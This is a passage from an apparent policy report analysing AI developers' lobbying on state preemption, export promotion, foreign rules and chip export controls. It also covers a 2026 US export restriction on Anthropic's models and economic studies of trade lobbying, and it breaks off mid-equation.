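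Second, on exports, Lehane asked the government to treat almost every country outside China and those aligned with it as a potential customer, and to use "commercial diplomacy" to raise American companies' share of those markets. American diplomats would encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" safety policies, and would organise a global ban on Chinese AI infrastructure, including Huawei's chips. He also wanted Washington to stop "less innovative countries" from imposing their copyright rules on American developers. His main example was the EU, which lets copyright holders opt out of having their work used for training.

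Lehane justified both sets of requests by citing competition with China. He argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that Chinese developers will ignore foreign copyright law, so either kind of rule would slow OpenAI but not DeepSeek.

In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also asked for both federal preemption of state laws on frontier models and a campaign to "combat restrictive foreign AI barriers". It wanted more resources for the State and Commerce departments' export promotion, and digital trade rules in future trade agreements. It argued that governments should generally not impose checkpoints on the development of AI models. Requiring approval before a large training run would be such a checkpoint.

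Google's most original request was for "home government" testing. A developer's own government would help assess its most capable models for national security risks, and other countries would accept the result instead of running their own tests, so the company wouldn't have to repeat similar tests in every market. But Google wanted the American evaluations to be voluntary, so foreign governments would be replacing their own tests with one that the US government couldn't require. The outside audits in Google's 2026 plan would give foreign governments more to rely on.

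Anthropic (2025) mostly asked for controls. It wanted the government to improve its ability to test powerful models, and said developers should have to test for critical national security risks if evidence of them emerged. It also wanted tighter limits on chip exports. Anthropic sells no chips, so those limits would cost it less than they would cost Nvidia or a cloud provider with data centres around the world.

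Meta was mainly worried about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It argued that export controls on them would let DeepSeek set the standard for the rest of the world, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want in the US AI* summarises Meta's other requests, along with Microsoft's. Microsoft had made its main request about foreign markets a few weeks earlier in its blog post *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep in the AI global*.

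| Developer | Rules at home | Foreign markets and rules | Material help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary testing in return for relief from state laws | Export diplomacy; pressure against foreign copyright rules | Loans, tax credits and guaranteed government purchases |
| Google | Preemption of state frontier laws; voluntary federal tests | Export promotion; pressure against foreign AI rules; foreign acceptance of American tests | Power for data centres; research funding |
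| Anthropic | Federal testing, compulsory if critical risks emerge | Tighter chip controls | 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 |
| Meta | Fewer conflicting state rules; an order declaring AI training fair use | No export controls on open models | Use of open models by federal agencies |
| Microsoft | Laws against deepfake fraud | No caps on American data centres in friendly countries | A modernised grid; permits for data centres |

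OpenAI and Google most closely fit the pattern of resisting rules at home while seeking their government's support abroad, and Anthropic fits it least. Meta and Microsoft mainly wanted their own government not to interfere with their business in foreign markets, which is closer to Nvidia's lobbying over the H200 than to a request for support.

### Opening markets

Microsoft objected to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how much AI computing capacity American companies could build in most countries, including Poland, India and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that customers there could no longer count on getting the capacity they needed and would turn to China. He wanted the US government to drop the caps but keep the security requirements for data centres.

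OpenAI also asked for an end to the caps, and Google objected to the burden on American cloud providers. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) instead urged the administration to preserve and strengthen the rule. The administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, a win for most of the large companies. But those companies had allies in the countries affected. The National (2025) reports that the US-UAE Business Council had encouraged its members to comment on the Action Plan. The administration also had its own reasons to scrap a Biden rule.

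In July 2025, the administration moved from lifting export limits to promoting exports when it published the Action Plan. One of the plan's aims was to export the "complete AI stack" to allies, according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The stack is everything a country needs to run AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. On the day the plan was published, President Trump also signed an executive order creating the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages for foreign buyers, and the Commerce Department can prioritise the ones it selects for diplomatic help and for federal loans and guarantees.

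The program is close to what OpenAI and Google had requested in March. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's own submission. Georgetown Law points out that the industry had lobbied heavily for the plan's commitment to deregulation. None of this shows that the companies changed the government's mind. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump AI Action Plan Key Insights* counts more than 90 recommendations in the plan, so almost any large company could find some of its requests among them.

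Government policy also shaped what OpenAI and Google asked for. President Trump had ordered a policy of AI "dominance" in January, and both companies quoted that order near the start of their submissions.

OpenAI and Meta also wanted the administration to declare that training on copyrighted material is fair use, but the plan doesn't address the question, according to Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). This is some evidence that the administration chose among requests according to its own priorities, though it may have just preferred to leave an unresolved legal dispute to the courts.

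Companies in the program have to obey export controls, but the government didn't ask them in return to accept any new oversight of their training runs. This matters for a compute agreement because the government has given up some of the leverage that Putnam's synergistic linkage depends on.

The United States also launched Pax Silica in December 2025, an initiative with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel to secure the supply chains behind AI. In November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with those five countries plus Britain, India, Qatar and the UAE, VOA reports. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and against "non-market policies", a phrase that American officials usually apply to China.

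OpenAI had proposed something similar in March 2025. Its "Compact for AI" would have given the United States and its allies easier access to one another's capital and supply chains, and set common security standards for data centres, to help them compete with China's alliances. The resemblance is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the declaration, because governments had worried about their dependence on Chinese minerals and Taiwanese chips for years, and VOA's account of the declaration mentions no AI developer.

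China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed and exclusive groupings in AI. The signing came days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, and the two governments still planned to discuss how to warn each other about AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. An agreement to limit training compute would be harder to combine with a US-led bloc that excluded China, because China would have to let outsiders check its data centres while the bloc was trying to keep technology away from it.

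### Resisting foreign rules

Meta's executives publicly asked the US government for help against European regulation. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said in a podcast interview that the US government should defend American technology companies against EU penalties. The next month Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said that a company facing discriminatory treatment in Europe should raise it with its home government. He also called the EU's draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models unworkable.

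The government acted quickly. At the Paris AI summit in February, Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Later that month Trump signed a memorandum in which he told officials to consider tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. In April Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the European Commission to argue against the draft Code. Of these acts, the letter is the most relevant to frontier developers because the Code covers the models above the 10^25 threshold.

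Zuckerberg objected to EU penalties before the memorandum covered them, along with taxes and regulations, and Kaplan objected to the draft Code before the letter about it. This is better evidence of influence than the Action Plan, but it isn't strong, because Trump had already objected to Europe's treatment of American technology companies in his first term, when his administration threatened tariffs over France's digital tax. Google's request to fight foreign barriers came after the Paris speech and the memorandum, so it can't have caused either.

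American pressure had little effect on the EU's rules for the largest models, which took effect on schedule that August. In November the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's separate rules on high-risk uses. Mistral and other European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure alone doesn't explain the proposal.

The US government's efforts to help its own companies soon threatened a foreign developer. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office warned that it could impose fees or restrictions on European service companies if the EU kept treating American ones unfairly, and it named Mistral among the companies that had benefited from access to the American market. Mistral had no control over the fines and taxes in dispute. Such a dispute would make a compute agreement harder, because each side could suspect the other of using inspections to harm its companies.

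### Finance, energy and data centres

Much of the material help developers want is domestic, even when they justify it by citing competition abroad. Lehane supported using a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans and guaranteed government purchases to finance American data centres. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres.

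The following month OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for chips. After criticism she said OpenAI was not seeking one, and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. The administration was more willing to help developers sell abroad, which cost it little, than to take on their financial risks.

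The link between a company's plans and a government's help is clearest in deals to build data centres abroad. In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to help foreign governments build data centres and offer their citizens customised versions of ChatGPT. Later that month it announced the first partnership, Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. OpenAI said it had developed the project in close coordination with the US government, and thanked President Trump for making it possible.

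The government had a real role in the deal, though OpenAI also had an obvious motive to flatter the president. The project needed American permission to export advanced chips, and Trump had announced a larger AI campus with the UAE during a state visit the week before. The Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk had tried to stop the deal unless it included xAI. He failed, but his attempt suggests that the companies saw the president's support as valuable and scarce.

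Microsoft had dealt with the same Emirati company, G42, a year earlier, under President Biden. Middle East AI News' *Microsoft chief urges Trump to scrap two-tier AI export policy* notes that when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, it went to great lengths to reassure the American government, which was concerned about G42's ties to China. So Washington did impose conditions when a company needed its approval. Those conditions covered where chips and technology might end up, but not how American developers trained their own models.

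In its March submission, Anthropic warned against moving development to authoritarian states, which it said were courting American developers with cheap energy. It argued that storing models there could expose them to theft or coercion, and urged the US government to speed up power projects at home for this reason. By July, however, Amodei had told staff in a memo that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states, according to WIRED. He distinguished taking their money from building data centres there, but the memo shows how hard it was for Anthropic to stay away from the region when competitors had access to Gulf capital.

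The French state helps Mistral in several ways. The state investment bank Bpifrance owns shares in Mistral and is working with it, Nvidia and an Emirati fund on a large data-centre campus near Paris. In February 2025 President Macron urged people to use Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. France also sided with Mistral in the AI Act negotiations, as described earlier. French leaders want a national AI company for their own reasons, so Mistral may not have needed to ask for much of this.

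Mistral also lobbies Washington. According to PYMNTS, the company used its comments on the Action Plan to support antitrust action, so that startups could compete with larger companies, and to warn against overregulating chip exports. So besides lobbying its home government, a multinational developer can ask a foreign government for help against that country's own companies.

In China, state support for AI is extensive but uneven. The central government set up a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan in January 2025, and funds backed by several city governments invested in the developer Zhipu that spring. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which financed it. Lehane called DeepSeek "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" but gave no figure. Unlike American developers, Chinese developers don't file public lobbying reports, so outsiders rarely learn whether a company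 asked for support or the state offered it.

### The argument from rivalry with China

Critics accuse American developers of citing competition with China to win both deregulation and subsidies. Platformer argued that OpenAI and Meta cited DeepSeek to support policies they had lobbied for before it was widely known. OpenAI's record on state law fits this criticism, since the company opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024, months before DeepSeek released its R1 model. OpenAI therefore had other reasons for its position, but its argument about DeepSeek could still be correct.

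Developers can consistently ask for both less regulation and more support. If American AI protects American security, it makes sense to remove obstacles at home and promote sales abroad. Developers add that a single national standard would be easier to follow than fifty state standards. Trade associations also link domestic regulation to policy abroad. In an October 2025 submission, NetChoice (2025) attacked both Europe's "protectionist" regulation and the patchwork of American state laws, and praised the administration for exporting American technology.

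A company's requests are better evidence of sincerity if they would help security but cost the company money. Few of the requests from 2025 fit that description. OpenAI supported keeping advanced AI from China, where it doesn't offer ChatGPT. Anthropic's support for chip controls is somewhat better evidence, since tighter controls could anger suppliers it depends on, but they could also hold back its Chinese competitors. Microsoft accepted security standards it could already meet but opposed the caps that would have limited its growth.

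Meta's request is the hardest to reconcile with its argument. Meta said the United States needed open models to beat China, but anyone in China can download them too. Platformer notes that researchers had already used Meta's Llama to build applications for the Chinese military. Meta could reply that China had good open models of its own, so restricting Llama would have achieved little.

The argument that burdensome state laws could weaken the United States against China became less convincing in 2026. OpenAI had made that argument to the White House, then endorsed Illinois's audit law while the rivalry with China continued. OpenAI could reply that SB 1047, the example it gave in 2025, was much stricter. But that would mean the danger came from particular duties, and the number of state bills was a poor reason for voluntary federal rules. The claim that companies want one national standard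 for the sake of security is more credible now that OpenAI is asking for a mandatory one.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes the most thorough case against the rivalry argument. He calls the policy it supports the "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes OpenAI's and Google's submissions as examples of the rhetoric behind it. He accepts that AI competition affects national security, but argues that giving up safety rules makes every country less safe. He says the sacrifice would be worthwhile only if deregulation produced a lasting lead, regulation substantially slowed innovation, and the extra speed improved security overall.

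On the first point, Abiri cites data showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He argues that such a brief lead does not justify permanently weaker rules. OpenAI used the same narrowing gap to argue for urgency. They disagree about how much a lead of a few months matters. Abiri expects rivals to copy each advance, in which case the country gains little by dropping its safeguards. His argument would be weaker if a short lead let a developer automate the next stage of AI research, because the lead could then grow.

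His second point relies partly on studies of environmental regulation, which have generally found small effects on competitiveness. Those studies are a reasonable guide to the effect of requiring developers to publish a safety plan or hire an auditor, because either costs very little compared with training a frontier model. They are a weaker guide to the effect of a limit on training compute, which would restrict the main thing developers compete on. The rivalry argument is therefore much stronger against a strict limit imposed by one country than against the modest state laws that OpenAI and Google were attacking in 2025.

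The argument about competition with China is weaker against a limit that also binds China. Lehane's complaint about state laws was that Chinese developers could escape them, and an international compute agreement with reliable verification would remove that advantage. Developers could still doubt that inspectors would catch a secret training run, or value American dominance over equal restraint. OpenAI's 2025 submission leans towards dominance, since Lehane wanted to ensure that American AI "prevails" over China's, and an equal limit on both countries would not ensure that.

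## Chip export controls, where developers and chipmakers disagree

American companies need a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of these chips, so BIS can limit training compute in China by refusing licences, without regulating any training run. Anthropic has lobbied for tighter limits and Nvidia for looser ones, while the big cloud providers have wanted some limits tightened and others loosened.

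### How the controls work

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for advanced chips bound for China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips. Under the conditions printed in the Federal Register, a chipmaker can ship at most half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. It must also show that it isn't diverting factory capacity from American buyers.

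Other rules depend on the destination. One was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which set caps for most countries, but BIS never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The replacement rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). For exports to any of these countries except the UAE, US-headquartered companies can avoid the licence requirement by meeting reporting conditions, which gives American cloud providers an advantage over local ones.

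A Chinese developer can train on chips it doesn't own by renting them in a Malaysian data centre. The November rule therefore also requires a licence for chips in any data centre that gives companies from China and other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is about that of 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Each chip performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 750 of them running at full rated speed for three months would perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far less than it takes to train a frontier model.

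Data centres that pool their chips count as one, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading a training run across several sites. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if the owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, as The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

A buyer can also move a chip after the sale, and location checks are meant to detect this. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This can reveal that a chip has moved from Singapore to China, but not that a Chinese company is using a chip in Singapore over the internet.

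### Who gains from a refused licence

Salop and Scheffman's theory of raising rivals' costs fits chip controls better than audits. A Chinese developer that can't buy H200s has to pay more for each extra unit of training compute, whether it rents chips abroad or uses less efficient ones at home. The controls cost an American developer almost nothing and may leave more chips for American buyers when supply is short.

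When Washington refuses Chinese chip orders, Nvidia loses the sales, but a cloud provider such as Microsoft can gain because it competes with Chinese companies for the scarce supply. The provider also rents out computing power around the world, so US restrictions on its data centres abroad can hurt it.

Microsoft's lobbying followed those interests. It opposed the Diffusion Rule's caps in early 2025 but later supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft backed the bill publicly and Amazon backed it in private conversations with Senate staff. Anthropic also supported it. Nvidia said the bill would restrict competition worldwide to solve a problem that didn't exist.

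| Company | Main stake | AI Diffusion Rule | Later measures on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells models | Keep and strengthen it | Supported the GAIN AI Act; opposed selling advanced chips to China |
| OpenAI | Sells models; plans data centres abroad | End the caps | No clear position on the chip bills |
| Microsoft | Rents out chips worldwide | End the caps but keep security requirements | Supported the GAIN AI Act |
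| Amazon | Rents out chips worldwide; designs its own | No clear position | Reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act in private |
| Google | Rents out chips worldwide; designs its own | Objected to the burden on cloud providers | No clear position on the chip bills |
| Nvidia | Sells chips | Opposed it | Opposed the GAIN AI Act; sought H200 sales; lobbied against parts of the 2026 bills |

OpenAI's positions don't fully align with those of either developers or chipmakers. In March 2025 it urged keeping advanced AI from China, which would handicap its Chinese rivals. But it also wanted a global ban on Huawei's chips, which would help Nvidia sell more chips.

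Anthropic has been the most consistent supporter of controls. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. But the controls Anthropic supports bind its competitors and suppliers, so its support doesn't show whether it would accept a limit on its own training compute.

### H200 sales and the chip bills

The GAIN AI Act failed in December 2025, when congressional negotiators left it out of the final annual defence bill (Mondaq, 2025). That month the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The January rule's condition on factory capacity gave American buyers some of the priority that the act would have written into law, but BIS could remove the condition without asking Congress.

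Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Tencent's share was 150,000. If those were all H200s, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in three months at full rated speed, more than ten times the compute threshold in American state laws. But none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

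Congress returned to the issue with three bills. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block licences for chip sales to countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales. A revised version would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. The MATCH Act would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China.

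In late September, Nvidia and AMD asked the administration to get provisions based on the AI OVERWATCH Act removed from the defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable, which cites Politico. They also wanted changes to the Chip Security Act. Both companies argued that overly broad restrictions would encourage China to develop its own chips faster.

The chipmakers' position weakened in November, after reports about ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping restricted chips reach China. Commerce Department agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, one of Nvidia's major customers. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, according to the New York Times. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November it added Megaspeed and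 six other companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

Anthropic and Nvidia were already arguing about smuggling in April 2025, when Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these examples as "tall tales". On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, accepted under oath that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to Representative Gregory Meeks. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. His testimony supports Anthropic's claim that smugglers were getting chips into China, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's examples or show how many chips got through.

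Nvidia tightened its own rules in the weeks before Huang testified. It announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips are and told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data centre with 10,000 chips could still rent 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the number at which the November rule requires a licence. This looks like hedging in Meckling's terms, because Nvidia adopted milder versions of rules that Congress seemed likely to impose.

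The Senate's version of the new defence bill includes all three chip bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the final version. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the restrictions for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Negotiators had not published a compromise text by then. The White House has suggested wording for the AI OVERWATCH Act without endorsing it. The GAIN AI Act was dropped at this stage a year earlier.

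### Slowing China or protecting Huawei

Nvidia argues that keeping it out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. Huawei could use the extra sales to expand production, improve its chips and eventually compete with Nvidia worldwide. Supporters of controls reply that fewer chips mean less training compute for Chinese developers now. They also cite congressional testimony that controls have slowed China's progress on its own AI chips, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

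Both sides could be right, because controls might slow Chinese training for several years while making Huawei stronger in the long run. Someone who expects the next few years of AI development to be decisive will care more about slowing Chinese training. Keeping Nvidia out of China helps Huawei a great deal if Huawei lacks customers, but much less if it lacks chipmaking equipment, because it then can't produce many more chips to sell. The MATCH Act would make that equipment harder to get, which would weaken Nvidia's argument.

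Nvidia's argument also assumes that China would let its companies buy American chips in large numbers. If Beijing discouraged those purchases, Huawei would have a protected market whatever Washington did. Such discouragement could be one reason none of the approved chips had shipped by May.

Export controls can make training in China slower and more expensive even if some chips get through, although opponents of tighter rules also argue that smuggling shows controls don't work. A stronger version of this objection is that new rules are of little use without people to enforce them. As of July, BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. It was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, S&P Global (2026) reports.

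### When Washington restricted Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government applied export-control law to Anthropic, an American developer. The company had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

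Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this one cited a law on interim controls for emerging technologies and a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered foreign nationals from every country, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic.

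Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, although the letter didn't order it to shut them down for Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restriction had lasted 18 days. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, but Anthropic kept Mythos 5 limited to selected partners.

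The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which had an interest in getting the restriction lifted, says the method revealed only software flaws that several weaker models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Amazon would have had reasons both for and against damaging Anthropic, because it develops competing models but is also a large investor in the company.

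The legal basis was doubtful. BIS had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export if the provider didn't transfer the underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable's users see its answers but not its parameters or code. The government could reply that a foreign developer might train its own model on enough of those answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because, under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the finished version of a program is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

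In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the law it cited. Kessler later said that Commerce's letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

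BIS's November rule on data centres raises a similar legal question. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export either, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. Congress had not passed the bill. If courts rejected BIS's reading of the law, BIS could lose some control over both foreign use of American models and Chinese use of rented chips.

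Anthropic complied and negotiated. It trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and a share of its computing power for government research. OpenAI avoided such a letter. On 26 June, at the government's request, it limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners.

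Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the day the letter arrived, that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It repeated its call for binding regulation when the restriction ended. This is better evidence of its views than its published plans, because it was losing sales at the time. It is still not conclusive, because Anthropic was negotiating with the Commerce Department and had good reason to sound cooperative, and a statutory process would have protected it from another sudden letter.

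The case also makes the administration's voluntary testing scheme look less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't use the scheme. He was describing a power over who may use a model, and the government can exercise that power quickly only once the model exists. The June letter did not bar Anthropic from starting another training run.

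Foreign customers lost access as abruptly as American ones, while the administration was urging other countries to build on American AI. An allied government now has reason to fear that Washington could withdraw without warning a model it relies on. That fear could make it more willing to pay for a domestic developer such as Mistral, and more cautious about a compute agreement that let American officials decide who gets access.

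## Statistical studies of corporate lobbying in other industries

Frontier AI has about three years of lobbying history and a handful of leading companies, which is too little data for statistical analysis. Researchers who study trade, pollution and foreign investment have records covering hundreds of firms, and some have tested ideas close to the theories described earlier. Their evidence is much better on whether large firms want import protection than on whether support abroad is effective.

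### Import protection and open markets

*Resisting Protectionism* (1988), by the political scientist Helen Milner, compares trade politics in the 1920s and the 1970s and argues that large companies do not always use their political influence to keep foreign competitors out. American industry faced economic trouble and foreign competition in both decades, but by the 1970s many more firms exported or had factories abroad, and those firms mostly resisted tariffs. A tariff could provoke retaliation against their exports and raise the cost of goods they imported from their own foreign plants.

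Milner relied on case studies, while later researchers used lobbying disclosures to examine many more firms. Kim (2017) found in *Political Cleavages within Industry* that much of the variation in American tariff rates lies within industries, so firms in the same industry can want different tariff policies. Productive exporters were more likely to lobby for lower tariffs, especially if their products were hard to substitute. An exporter with a distinctive product keeps most of the benefit of a tariff cut, so it has less reason to leave the lobbying to others. Its domestic competitors also have less to fear from imports that their customers don't consider substitutes.

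Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti (2022), in *Lobbying for Globalization*, studied lobbying only on trade agreements, which Kim did not separate from other trade policies. They collected every company lobbying report that named a bill to ratify one of twelve American free trade agreements, then worked out which side each company was on. They could tell from the reports in only about 30% of cases, and used company websites and public statements from the time for the rest. They also ran two wider keyword searches, which picked up lobbying during negotiations and on an agreement that Congress never voted on.

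| Search | Firms | Reports | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification bills for twelve agreements | 112 | 803 | 99.25% |
| US–Korea agreement, by keyword, 2000–2011 | 90 | 588 | 97.8% |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership, by keyword, 2016 | 276 | 1,041 | 98.4% of firms with a known position |

In the first search, the only opponents were two textile firms, which opposed the agreement with Korea but supported those with Colombia and Panama. Multinationals were also much more likely to lobby at all. In *Lobbying for Globalisation*, the version published in the *Economic Journal*, Blanga-Gubbay, Conconi and Parenti (2025) again found that large multinationals in favour of the agreements dominated the lobbying. *The Breakdown of Industrial Opposition to Trade* (2017) reached a similar conclusion from data on industry attitudes to fifteen American agreements.

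These shares describe only the firms that lobbied. A small manufacturer that expected to lose sales to Korean imports but did not lobby would not appear in them. To explain why such firms did not lobby, Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues use a model in which the biggest winners from an agreement have more at stake than the biggest losers, so only the winners find lobbying worth the cost. Trade unions did oppose the agreements, but manufacturing firms outspent them by more than fifty to one.

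The researchers also estimated how each firm's spending varied between agreements. A 1% larger gain in access to foreign customers was associated with about 0.06% more spending, and a 1% larger gain in access to foreign suppliers with about 0.16% more. A 1% larger increase in import competition was associated with about 0.06% less spending. So the firms minded competition at home, but not enough to oppose the agreements.

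The direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. Because companies don't report spending by bill, the researchers had to divide each report's total equally among the broad subjects it listed. They also added a dollar to every figure because zero has no logarithm, which makes the percentages depend partly on the unit of money. The pattern held when they counted reports instead of dollars.

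Firms spent more when an agreement was in political trouble, for example when the president's party did not control Congress. This supports the earlier warning against measuring influence by spending. Lobbyists also filed many reports on the Trans-Pacific Partnership, but President Trump withdrew the United States from it in his first week in office.

Despite the near-unanimous support for trade agreements, large firms might still accept import protection if a government offered it separately. A trade agreement is reciprocal, so an American firm that loses some protection at home gains customers abroad. Congress also had to accept or reject each of these agreements as a whole, so a firm could not keep its own tariff and take the rest. Blanga-Gubbay and colleagues say that, in their model, large firms would lobby for a higher tariff if one country were setting it for one industry. They note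 in a VoxEU column that several earlier studies support the standard view that domestic firms have nothing to gain from removing such tariffs.

A ban on Chinese AI models would be a one-sided measure for a single industry, so Milner's finding is only a partial guide to whether American developers would want one. Developers with large foreign sales might still fear retaliation. Kim's results suggest that how easily customers can switch also matters. If a free Chinese model becomes a close substitute for what OpenAI sells, OpenAI has more reason to want protection than it did when its models were clearly better.

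A firm that supports a trade agreement is also supporting government help abroad, since its own government is negotiating better access to a foreign market. A multinational can therefore oppose tariffs at home and still want its government to be very active overseas. Evidence that large firms resist import protection doesn't show that they want governments to leave markets alone.

### When firms want stricter rules

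The amount a firm pays in tariffs rises with the value of the goods it sells, while many regulations cost it about the same however much it sells. In *Narrowing the Channel* (2020), Gulotty argues that this difference explains why regulatory barriers to trade have survived while tariffs have fallen. Under a 5% tariff, an exporter that sells $1 billion of goods pays $50 million, and one that sells $1 million pays $50,000. A compulsory test that costs each of them $500,000 takes 0.05% of the large exporter's sales and half of the small one's. The large exporter therefore wants the tariff removed but may be happy to keep the test.

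Gulotty's earlier thesis, *Governing trade beyond tariffs*, says that the most internationalised firms have no competitive interest in removing regulatory barriers. This is an important qualification to Milner. A multinational may oppose tariffs and still favour product rules that keep out smaller foreign competitors, so a researcher who looked only at its tariff lobbying would mistake it for a free trader. A compulsory AI audit with no exemption for small developers could also keep out smaller competitors.

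Kennard's study of climate policy, discussed earlier for the case of Xcel, concerns costs that rise with output. In the simplest version, two firms sell the same product and have no costs other than those of the rule. The rule adds c₁ to the first firm's cost per unit and c₂ to the second's, and α is the price at which nobody would buy. The first firm's profit is then:

profit = [(α − 2c₁ + c₂) / 3]²

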